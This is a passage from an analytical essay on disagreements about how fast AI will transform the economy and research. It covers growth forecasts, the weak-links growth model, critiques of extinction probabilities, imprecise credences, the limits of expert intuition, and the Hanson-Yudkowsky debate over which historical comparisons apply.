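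Some of the delay may come from AI itself. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had gained only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. The agent benchmarks the group examined do not distinguish between these two cases.

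Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work in software. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut coding time to zero and changed nothing else, a team would finish its projects 1.5 times as fast. This helps explain how engineers can report very large gains in coding while their companies still need them.

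He applies the same reasoning to self-improving AI. A company might automate its research and still not have AI with human-like creativity, an economy that runs on AI, or superintelligence, because each has its own obstacles. Clinical trials of a new treatment often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, so better drug design removes only part of the wait. Some tasks, such as forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead, may have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

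In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two case studies from August 2026 as early evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. That fits METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations, but the evidence covers only agents from that summer, and the disagreement is about later ones.

Slow diffusion is the first of six theses that AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes. Software reaches users over the internet, without any need to rebuild factories, and AI companies' revenue is already growing very fast. A sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the reorganising. It could learn how a company works, connect its systems and train its staff, or run a new company without the old habits. Kapoor and his co-authors call the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks "technological determinism".

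Present-day adoption cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about AI much more capable than anything people have adopted so far. Both can accept what the historian Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told other historians in November, that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Narayanan himself says the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, and he gives self-improving AI as an example.

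### Growth forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

Economists' forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth vary widely. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. In 12 of them, AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth. The lowest forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu and the highest from GATE, a model built by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI. The table shows these two and four in between, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs, and two teams of economists that each included Anton Korinek.

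| Forecast | Yearly growth from AI, in percentage points | Main assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | Companies profitably automate 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | AI affects 10–15% of the economy over two decades |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive and innovation speeds up |
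| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE (2025) | 30 | Enough computing power automates most tasks within two decades |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Some cover the United States and others the world, and the two largest are total growth rates. The 18% also depends on full automation arriving on schedule, and Erdil has said that he does not predict 30% growth over the next ten years, although his model produces it with some reasonable inputs. The range has barely changed since then. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) put it at 0.1% to 30%.

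Acemoglu's forecast is an example of staying close to demonstrated facts. He started with one estimate that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy, and another that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. Existing studies suggested that AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by an average of 27%. After allowing for costs other than labour, he forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

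All the calculation's inputs come from studies of existing AI. This is a strength, but also a weakness, because the calculation makes no allowance for AI learning to do many more tasks by 2034. Leaving this out is also an intuitive leap, and it is easy to miss because it is an omission.

### Weak links

Some economists accept that AI may automate nearly everything but still expect slow growth for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why with a model in which output depends on many essential tasks, so the slow ones limit the total. Similarly, if a journey consists of an hour's walk and an hour on a train, an infinitely fast train would only halve the time, because the traveller still has to walk.

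In the model, a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Leaving out the weights for more and less important tasks, output Y depends on the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of each task as follows:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is ½, this becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, the same arithmetic as for the journey. When σ is below 1, output can never exceed the amount of the scarcest task, however much there is of the others. When σ is 1 or more, making even one task infinitely productive makes output infinite.

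Now suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and changes nothing else. If those tasks used to account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. The table gives the result for that value and two higher ones.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
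| Half of all paid labour (33%) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With σ at 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth. If AI could never do 5% of tasks, output would rise 3.6-fold in total, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tasks might include running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. Jones has pointed out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than one in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

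The result depends heavily on σ. In the bottom row, raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 turns a large one-off gain into something beyond any historical comparison. The calculation also holds the remaining tasks constant, so it assumes that people whose jobs AI takes over do no other work. If they moved into the scarce tasks, output would rise further.

Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to US history. In the model, a company uses people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper, and automation is the switch from people to machines. They found that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950, 87% of later productivity growth in US private business would have been lost.

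The model behind these results supports caution about untested steps, but it also relies on a large one. It needs the share of tasks automated in each period, which nobody has recorded. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

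### When the weak links give way

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. In this version, new ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Machines then take over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more research. This feedback loop is a broader version of the one in the AI Futures Model, covering the whole economy.

In one of the model's two versions, machines throughout the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do them all.

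In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, though in practice growth would hit some limit that the model leaves out. Income does not become infinite if some essential tasks always need people. Growth in this version is already 4.2% at its start in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so the model already departs from the historical record in its first year.

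A single number, Φ, determines whether growth levels off or explodes. It measures how strongly the loop feeds itself. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever quite reaching it, Φ is approximately

(a + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ g

where a is how fast people improve, x is how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks, and g is the economy's initial growth, all per year. Jones and Tonetti set a at 0.5% and g at 3%. In the private-business version x is 1.7%, which puts Φ just below 1, and in the computer version x is 4%, which puts it at about 2. Above 1, growth explodes.

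Modest changes would be enough to produce an explosion in the private-business version. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, gives a Φ of 1.3, above the explosion threshold of 1. But how far Φ exceeds 1 matters more than whether it does. A rough formula in the paper puts the time to the explosion at 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × the initial growth of income per person). With a Φ of 1.3 and growth of 2%, that is about 170 years. For the computer version, the formula gives 23 years and the full simulation gives about 40. Even without an explosion, growth in the private-business version would eventually level off at 19% a year, above the usual threshold for transformative AI, though only after a very long transition.

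Explosive growth within a few decades therefore requires machines to improve much faster than they have across the economy as a whole, and to take over practically every essential task. If tasks substitute for one another more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume, machines need to take over fewer of them. We cannot tell from the data from 1950 to 2023 whether AI will meet these conditions.

### What the model may be missing

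Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to an earlier version of the paper, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thought the model sensible as an account of past automation but saw little in it that was specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He suggested five ways in which it may understate AI's effects:

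- **Research can aim at the bottlenecks.** In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once. In reality, companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back.
- **AI ideas are not separate from other ideas.** The model has one stock of knowledge, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular.
- **Old data may be a poor guide.** The model fixes how productive research is, but AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, and choose better experiments.
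- **AI may act as extra workers.** A growing supply of digital labour would ease the main constraint in the model, which is that human labour grows and improves slowly.
- **People and machines work together on a single task.** The model treats them as substitutes, so better machines do not make a person better at a task that only people can do.

The point about bottlenecks seems the most damaging, because it follows from the model's own logic. The scarcer a task becomes relative to others, the more a company can earn by automating it. Narayanan's example of clinical trials is the natural reply, since money and intelligence can shorten a trial only so far when doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients. The point about people and machines also matters, because Jones and Tonetti chose the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, partly "via introspection". That rate sets long-run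 growth whenever people still do some tasks.

Digital workers add less than they first appear to. The model already lets a machine replace a person completely at any task it can do cheaply enough, so extra digital workers change the outcome only if they multiply faster than ordinary machines or can do tasks that machines can't. Their effect therefore depends largely on how soon AI can do the hardest tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones on similar grounds and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

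Coey admitted that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and quoted the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model. Until somebody builds and tests such a model, his five points are reasons to widen the range around Jones and Tonetti's figures, but they don't supply a better central estimate.

AI could be dangerous even while growth is slow. Jones (2026) observes in the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Faster growth requires machines that can do nearly every task, whereas breaking a single link can be enough to cause a disaster. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before its effects showed up in the growth figures.

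## The case against putting a number on it

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely AI is to pass every human expert before 2029, but both give a percentage. Some critics doubt that anyone can justify a precise one. Nobody has seen AI of this kind, so past trends may not hold once it arrives, and forecasters have no similar events from which to calculate a base rate. Some critics want governments to disregard the figures, others would give a range instead of a single figure, and others mainly object that the figures come without reasons.

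### Extinction forecasts and public policy

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability by appealing to past cases, to a theory, or to a record of good judgment. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that all three fail for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, often called p(doom).

Car insurers have plenty of past cases. Their estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers they compare that driver with, which is close enough for their purposes. For AI, people have tried extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these indicates whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

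Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's farming. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory. A LessWrong essay, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, argues that new data can settle disagreements about asteroids because people accept the same mechanism and dispute only the quantities in it, whereas people who disagree about AI start from different accounts of what causes what.

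That leaves judgment, which varies widely from person to person. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to show on the chart.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record would not show whom to trust. Someone who predicts elections well gives us no reason to believe their prediction that aliens will land. They also concluded that nobody could detect a forecaster's tendency to overestimate very unlikely events. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that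 the better forecaster had the better score.

That conclusion is too strong. The bias hardly affects the overall score because only one question in a hundred is about an event that rare. Somebody who checked only the 1% forecasts would find a large error much sooner. If 1% is correct, the chance that none of 300 unrelated events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a forecaster who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events will look suspect after about 300 of them. The main obstacle is that the check would have to use questions similar to the one about AI and extinction, and nobody has 300 of those.

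Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind researchers or companies using extinction forecasts. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They also favour forecasting AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record. Their argument therefore does little to weaken a forecast of when AI will reach a given time horizon.

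A reader commented under the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about something unprecedented. They recommended policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted those policies to also do good if the risk is high.

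### A range in place of a number

People say "50%" both about a coin they have tossed thousands of times and about questions they know nothing about. The notes to the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* call it "insane" to use one number for both. An imprecise credence avoids this by giving a range of probabilities.

Suppose someone listens to Erdil and Kokotajlo and decides that she would be ignoring how fast AI is improving if she went below 10%, and how much could still get in the way if she went above 50%. Between those limits, she finds no reason to prefer one number to another. Her imprecise credence is 10–50%. This range is not a margin of error around a best guess, because she has no weights with which to average the numbers in it. If she thought 10%, 30% and 50% were equally likely to be the right figure, for example, she could average them and say 30%.

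A single probability and a range lead to different betting behavior. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the event happens. Someone whose probability is 30% will buy the ticket for anything less than 30 cents and sell it for anything more. Someone whose probability is a range of 10–50% will buy below 10 cents and sell above 50 cents, but need not do either at prices in between.

When evidence arrives, she applies Bayes' rule to every number in the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises 10% to 31% and 50% to 80%, so her range moves up but gets slightly wider. A range covering everything between 0% and 100% would never move, because however strong the evidence, some starting figures would be low enough to stay near zero. She can therefore learn from evidence only if she rules some numbers out in advance. But she has no rule for choosing 10% over 8% as the lower limit, so setting the limits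 also takes more precision than her evidence supports.

### Choosing with a range

A hypothetical government will lose $100 billion if the event happens, unless it has paid for preparations that would prevent the whole loss. At a probability of 30%, preparing saves an expected $30 billion, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. The table shows the results for a range of 10–50%.

| Cost of preparing | Expected net gain at 10% | Expected net gain at 50% | Better option |
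|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion | Prepare |
| $20 billion | −$10 billion | $30 billion | Neither |
| $60 billion | −$50 billion | −$10 billion | Wait |

Preparing is better at every probability in the range in the cheap case, and worse at every probability in the expensive one. At $20 billion, it is better at some probabilities and worse at others, so the two options are incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, a discount of $1 billion would make preparing the better choice. But at $19 billion, preparing still loses money at 10% and gains it at 50%, so the options remain incomparable.

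The government still has to choose, so it needs another rule. If it judges each option by its worst expected result, it will prepare, because waiting could cost $50 billion. If it judges each by its best, it will wait, because waiting might cost only $10 billion. The debate is then about how cautious to be, which is arguably an improvement, since voters can have a reasonable view on caution without knowing anything about AI research.

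### Numbers without reasons

Ben Landau-Taylor of Bismarck Analysis, a research firm, published an essay in March 2024 called *Probability Is Not a Substitute for Reasoning*. He has written that researchers know a good deal about when combining many people's forecasts is useful, and that forecasts of AGI's arrival are "a very long way" from meeting those conditions.

*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, by a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, quotes him and gives examples of missing reasoning. When 50 superforecasters estimated how Covid-19 began, the published analysis said they had used base rates, scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, without specifying any of them. The essay attributes this partly to forecasting tournaments, which need dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters. Competitors therefore do best by getting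 each answer roughly right and moving on, and have little incentive to spend a week on one question and write down what they learned.

The FutureSearch co-founder would accept a single figure with a good argument behind it, but not a range without one. The AI Futures Project does fairly well by this standard because readers can change its model's inputs and see how the dates move. However, many of those inputs are Kokotajlo's own median estimates.

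Simulation can make such judgments look like measurements. In *Matters of Degree*, Recht (2026) described how weather forecasters simulate many possible futures, count how many have rain on Sunday, and treat the count as a degree of belief. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it reports that AI's research taste sped up its own improvement in 38% of simulations. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the actual weather and adjust their models thousands of times, but nobody has yet been able to check a simulation of AI taking over AI research against a real case.

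### Acting without a number

The usual reply to all these critics is that people must act whether or not they name a probability, and their actions imply one. A government that refuses to spend $20 billion to prevent a $100 billion loss is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 20%.

This argument works well against anyone who wants governments to ignore probability altogether, but less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that the available figures are unreliable. At most, the government's refusal shows that it acted as if the probability were below 20%, and it doesn't show even that if the government doubted the preparations would work. Even when a decision does imply a probability, that probability may be a bad estimate.

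Theorems by Cox and de Finetti seem to support the reply. Each proved that anyone whose judgments meet certain conditions of rationality must follow the rules of probability. But Davis (2013) pointed out in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that such theorems establish only that some probability model exists, not that a useful one does.

The reply is right that imprecise credences have a real drawback. Suppose somebody offers to sell the $1 ticket for 20 cents, and somebody else later offers to buy one for 30 cents. Accepting both offers makes 10 cents whatever happens. A person with a credence of 10–50% may turn down both and miss the 10 cents, while anyone with a single figure would accept at least one. She can avoid this by considering the offers together, if she knows that both are coming. A single figure would make her choices more consistent without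 making her better informed about AI.

### What numbers reveal

Numbers also make it easier to notice disagreements. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They told the story to show how differently people interpret the same number. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, they might have assumed that she agreed with them.

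Putting numbers on an argument can also reveal gaps that words alone would not show. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 also possible, and that progress would "more likely than not" accelerate a lot afterwards. Both steps have to happen, so the whole forecast is more than 50% likely only if their probabilities average more than about 70%.

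This is a strong reply to people who would rather use only words, but a range shows disagreement nearly as well as a single number. Someone who says 10–50% clearly disagrees with someone who says 0.01–0.1%. Landau-Taylor's complaint also still applies, because the figures show that two people disagree but not why.

A number can also mislead the public. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) compared an AI researcher who gives a 20% chance of extinction to a financial adviser who gives a portfolio a 0.05% chance of going bust. A client who later learned that the adviser had guessed would be angry, even if the guess was sincere. Valentine suggested that researchers could say there are no good models before giving a figure, but noted that people tend to quote the figure without the warning. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda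 declines to give a number. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he told an interviewer that he was not very confident in his own answer, and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the figures seem more important than they are.

### Skill on partly new questions

Defenders of forecasting can also point out that forecasters have done fairly well on events that were partly new. By early 2024, forecasts on the website Metaculus were better than chance on AI questions, though clearly worse than on all questions. Their average Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.182 on AI questions and 0.11 on all questions. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

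Since then, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasters have matched or beaten the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander called AI progress an anomaly because leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

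This record shows that forecasts of new technology can have some value, which Narayanan and Kapoor never denied about milestones. It provides little support for extinction forecasts, which nobody can score. Forecasters who are good at one kind of question are not always good at even similar ones. Around 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did much worse when asked what would happen if some other event came first.

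Narayanan and Kapoor expected extinction forecasts to be too high, partly because people who believe AI is powerful are more likely to become AI researchers. But the forecasters underestimated AI progress. That is a reason not to assume that they exaggerate everything about AI, though it doesn't show that their extinction forecasts are too low, since fast progress and loss of control are separate questions.

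A forecaster with a good record can still be unable to tell a 30% chance from a 40% one on an unfamiliar question, so good records do little to weaken the case for giving ranges.

### Comparing Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures make most sense as betting odds, which indicate the bets each man should accept. They should not be read as two measurements of the same quantity, because both depend heavily on judgment. Erdil's "around 20%" was "maybe" 10–20% when he put it in his own words. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, while going from 20% to 50%, the gap between the two men, multiplies them by 4. The uncertainty in Erdil's own estimate is therefore large relative to their disagreement.

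Patel reported that both considered the gap fairly small and agreed the world needs a workable plan in either case. The government example shows why that is reasonable. If preparations cost less than $20 billion, they are worth buying at either 20% or 50%. The two figures lead to different choices only when the cost is between $20 billion and $50 billion.

Slowing AI development may be a real case of this kind, because it would be expensive. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI without a substantial slowdown, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But they also disagree about how well powerful AI would treat people, so they might still disagree about a pause even if they agreed on a probability.

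## Why intuitions are hard to turn into shared arguments

Kokotajlo and Erdil have explained their reasons to each other more than once and still give different figures. Since both figures depend on judgment, agreement would require one man to pass his judgment on to the other. People can sometimes do this. In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. The researchers asked about specific incidents and pieced together a set of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and new nurses could then learn the signs from a training programme.

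Those researchers could ask about past cases, and a blood test eventually showed whether the nurse had been right. AI forecasters have neither past cases nor a test, so however fully they describe a hunch about transformative AI, their listeners can't tell which parts of it to trust.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, used the nurses as an example of real skill. Klein had spent much of his career studying how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly, while much of Kahneman's work showed how often confident judgments are wrong. After several years of work, they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert has had long practice at reading those signs, with quick and clear feedback. According to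 Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

Long-range AI forecasting has few regularities to rely on, though perhaps more than political forecasting. Kahneman and Klein thought that long-term political forecasts, like predictions of individual share prices, have practically no reliable signs to go on. They cited a long study by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. AI has some regularities that politics lacks, such as the growth of time horizons, which forecasters can use to predict next year's test scores. But the date of transformative AI also depends on laws, wars, company decisions and what happens once AI does most AI research, and nobody knows whether any sign visible today predicts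 those.

Long-range forecasters also get little practice. A fire commander may attend hundreds of fires in a decade, while somebody who makes ten-year forecasts one at a time can finish only four in a forty-year career. Making many forecasts at once helps less than it might seem to, because forecasts about the same decade of AI tend to be right or wrong together.

Feedback is slow and can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true. AI forecasts could also be self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed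 it was. Conversely, if people act on a warning and avert the danger, the forecaster may look foolish.

Sceptics' intuitions fail the same test. An economist who feels that growth never changes much has learned this from a fairly regular environment with yearly feedback, but only from economies in which people did the research. Similarly, Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage, a situation that their experience of ordinary fires doesn't cover.

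Experts are often skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, an AI researcher might be very good at guessing which experiment will work next week, have no skill at predicting when the economy will be automated, and feel equally sure about both. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot tell a skilled hunch from an unskilled one by how it feels. Confidence often depends on how coherent a story is, even when the evidence for it is poor.

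Klein stressed that true experts notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. People who expect AI to break with history could say they have noticed just that. They may be right, but a doctor who notices that a case is strange searches carefully for the diagnosis instead of trusting the first guess.

### Strong priors and weak arguments

In *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), Matt Clancy offers a simpler account of the stalemate. Clancy has worked on innovation policy at Open Philanthropy and doubts that AI will cause explosive growth. He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak, and that people are right not to change their minds much in response to weak evidence. Their views, he argues, come instead from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it directly about AI.

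In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster initially gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. Suppose a sceptic and a technologist start from these figures and agree that a new piece of evidence is twice as likely if such a year is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, or 9.5%, and the technologist's rise from 1:3 to 2:3, or 40%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 30, but, as with the two doctors, the ratio of their odds hasn't changed and is still 6.3.

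The table shows what happens if they see more evidence of the same strength, with each piece independent of the others.

| Pieces of evidence seen | Sceptic | Technologist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 40.0% | 30.5 |
| 3 | 29.6% | 72.7% | 43.1 |
| 6 | 77.1% | 95.5% | 18.4 |

Raising the sceptic from 5% to 75% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 57, or almost six pieces that each double the odds. The same evidence would raise the technologist from 25% to 95%, leaving the gap at 20 points again. Evidence against explosive growth can make the two appear to agree more. If both see something they consider half as likely in a world where explosive growth is coming as in one where it isn't, they drop to 2.6% and 14.3%. The gap shrinks to 12 points, but neither has persuaded the other. The ratio of their odds measures their disagreement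 better than the gap in points, because it stays the same in both cases.

Clancy gives the weak-links model as one example of a weak argument. It produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. Economists could have built the same model and got the same curves whether or not explosive growth was coming, so the curves alone have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review from the other side of the debate, makes the same complaint, concluding that many of the arguments against explosive growth lack numbers "or are otherwise weak".

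Clancy admits that his explanation is partly circular. If a strong argument is one that changes minds, then arguments that changed nobody's mind were weak by definition. The explanation becomes more informative if we ask how a lifetime of evidence could outweigh them. Suppose an economist has seen thirty things in her career, such as the arrival of the personal computer without a lasting jump in growth, and each lowered her odds of an explosion by 6%. Together they multiply her odds by

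0.94³⁰ ≈ 0.16

This reduces the odds by a factor of 6.4, which is about enough to lower a probability from 25% to 5%. She probably couldn't list the thirty observations in a debate, and any one of them would sound trivial.

However, she may multiply them only if they are independent. If most of them reflect the same fact, that US growth has been steady, she should count that fact once. Kahneman and Klein warn that redundant, flimsy evidence makes people too confident. Technologists can make the same mistake, since thirty impressive AI demonstrations may all reflect one trend.

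Other writers think the disagreement has more specific causes. Coey attributes it largely to weak links, and AI Frontiers traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. All three writers, Clancy included, could be right, because anyone who has to choose a value for an assumption without much data will fall back on general experience. But if a few assumptions account for most of the gap, a good measurement of one of them could narrow it more than years of debate.

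### Choosing what to compare AI with

People can also agree on the historical record and disagree about which part of it is relevant. Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 dialogue in Asterisk. Besiroglu pointed out that growth had sped up before, and that several East Asian economies had grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. He thought this ruled out a very low prior, so people should judge the arguments for growth of about 20% on their merits without waiting for a watertight model. Clancy accepted that comparable accelerations had happened.

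The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) uses East Asia to suggest that the same kind of growth would be hard to achieve. It likens the most extreme of Anthropic's economic scenarios, growth of 15.4% a year, to the pace that turned China from a poor farming society into a high-technology economy over a quarter of a century. Broadband, by comparison, added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. Besiroglu treats China's growth as a precedent, while the Bennett School uses it to measure how much AI would have to do. The comparison fits neither purpose well, because China could adopt methods that richer countries had already worked out, and the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy.

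Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about comparisons of this kind on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected AI progress to resemble economic growth, with improvements coming from many places and spreading between them.

Hanson rejected the idea that he was relying on analogy while Yudkowsky looked at the case itself. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argued that everyone has to use abstractions, which keep some details of a thing and drop the rest. For example, to work out the energy a hammer delivers, we need only its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil. Hanson took his abstractions for AI from research on innovation and economic growth. In those terms, he thought, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry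 were similar enough to AI to be useful comparisons.

Yudkowsky replied with *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), and Hanson answered in the comments that people always make sense of new things with concepts they collected from old ones. A later comment in that discussion translates Yudkowsky's scenario into economists' terms, as a sudden speed-up caused by a wider feedback channel. Thousands of researchers had tested the economists' concepts for such cases over decades. MinibearRex (2012) summarised Hanson's general rule from the post *Test Near, Apply Far* as avoiding new abstractions that apply only to distant things, and first making sure that a concept is useful in familiar cases. People who use a concept on familiar cases find out where it misleads them. Hanson later warned in *Vet Abstractions* that the reliability of abstract reasoning varies with context in complicated ways.

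Yudkowsky argued that human brains invented farming and industry but stayed much the same afterward, whereas an AI that does AI research would be improving the thing that does the research. If none of Hanson's earlier cases had that structure, they were a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve.

Yudkowsky examined the limits of comparison in the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*. One character says that somebody who has watched many people sleep can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours, but should be less sure about a cat. Plato objects that every software project manager will then claim that their project differs from others as much as a cat differs from a human. The reply is that such managers are fools "and nothing can be done about it".

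Plato has found a real weakness, because Yudkowsky offers no rule for telling a real difference, like the one between cats and people, from a manager's excuse. A poor comparison is also only a reason to be less certain. Someone who learns that cats are unlike people should be less confident in an estimate of eight hours, but has no reason yet to expect sixteen. Hanson's rule has a different weakness. A concept can pass every test on familiar cases because they all lack the feature that will matter later. For example, the three facts about a hammer can be used to predict how hard it hits, but not that a wooden handle burns.

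Some nearer tests of Yudkowsky's idea now exist, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. This is the kind of evidence Hanson's rule requires, but it doesn't settle the argument, because a doubling could be part of a gradual acceleration or the start of a sudden one. The two men didn't settle it in 2008 either. In their collected edition, Yudkowsky's "True Sources of Disagreement" (chapter 47) comes right after Hanson's "Wrapping Up" (chapter 46).

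### Questions people have already answered

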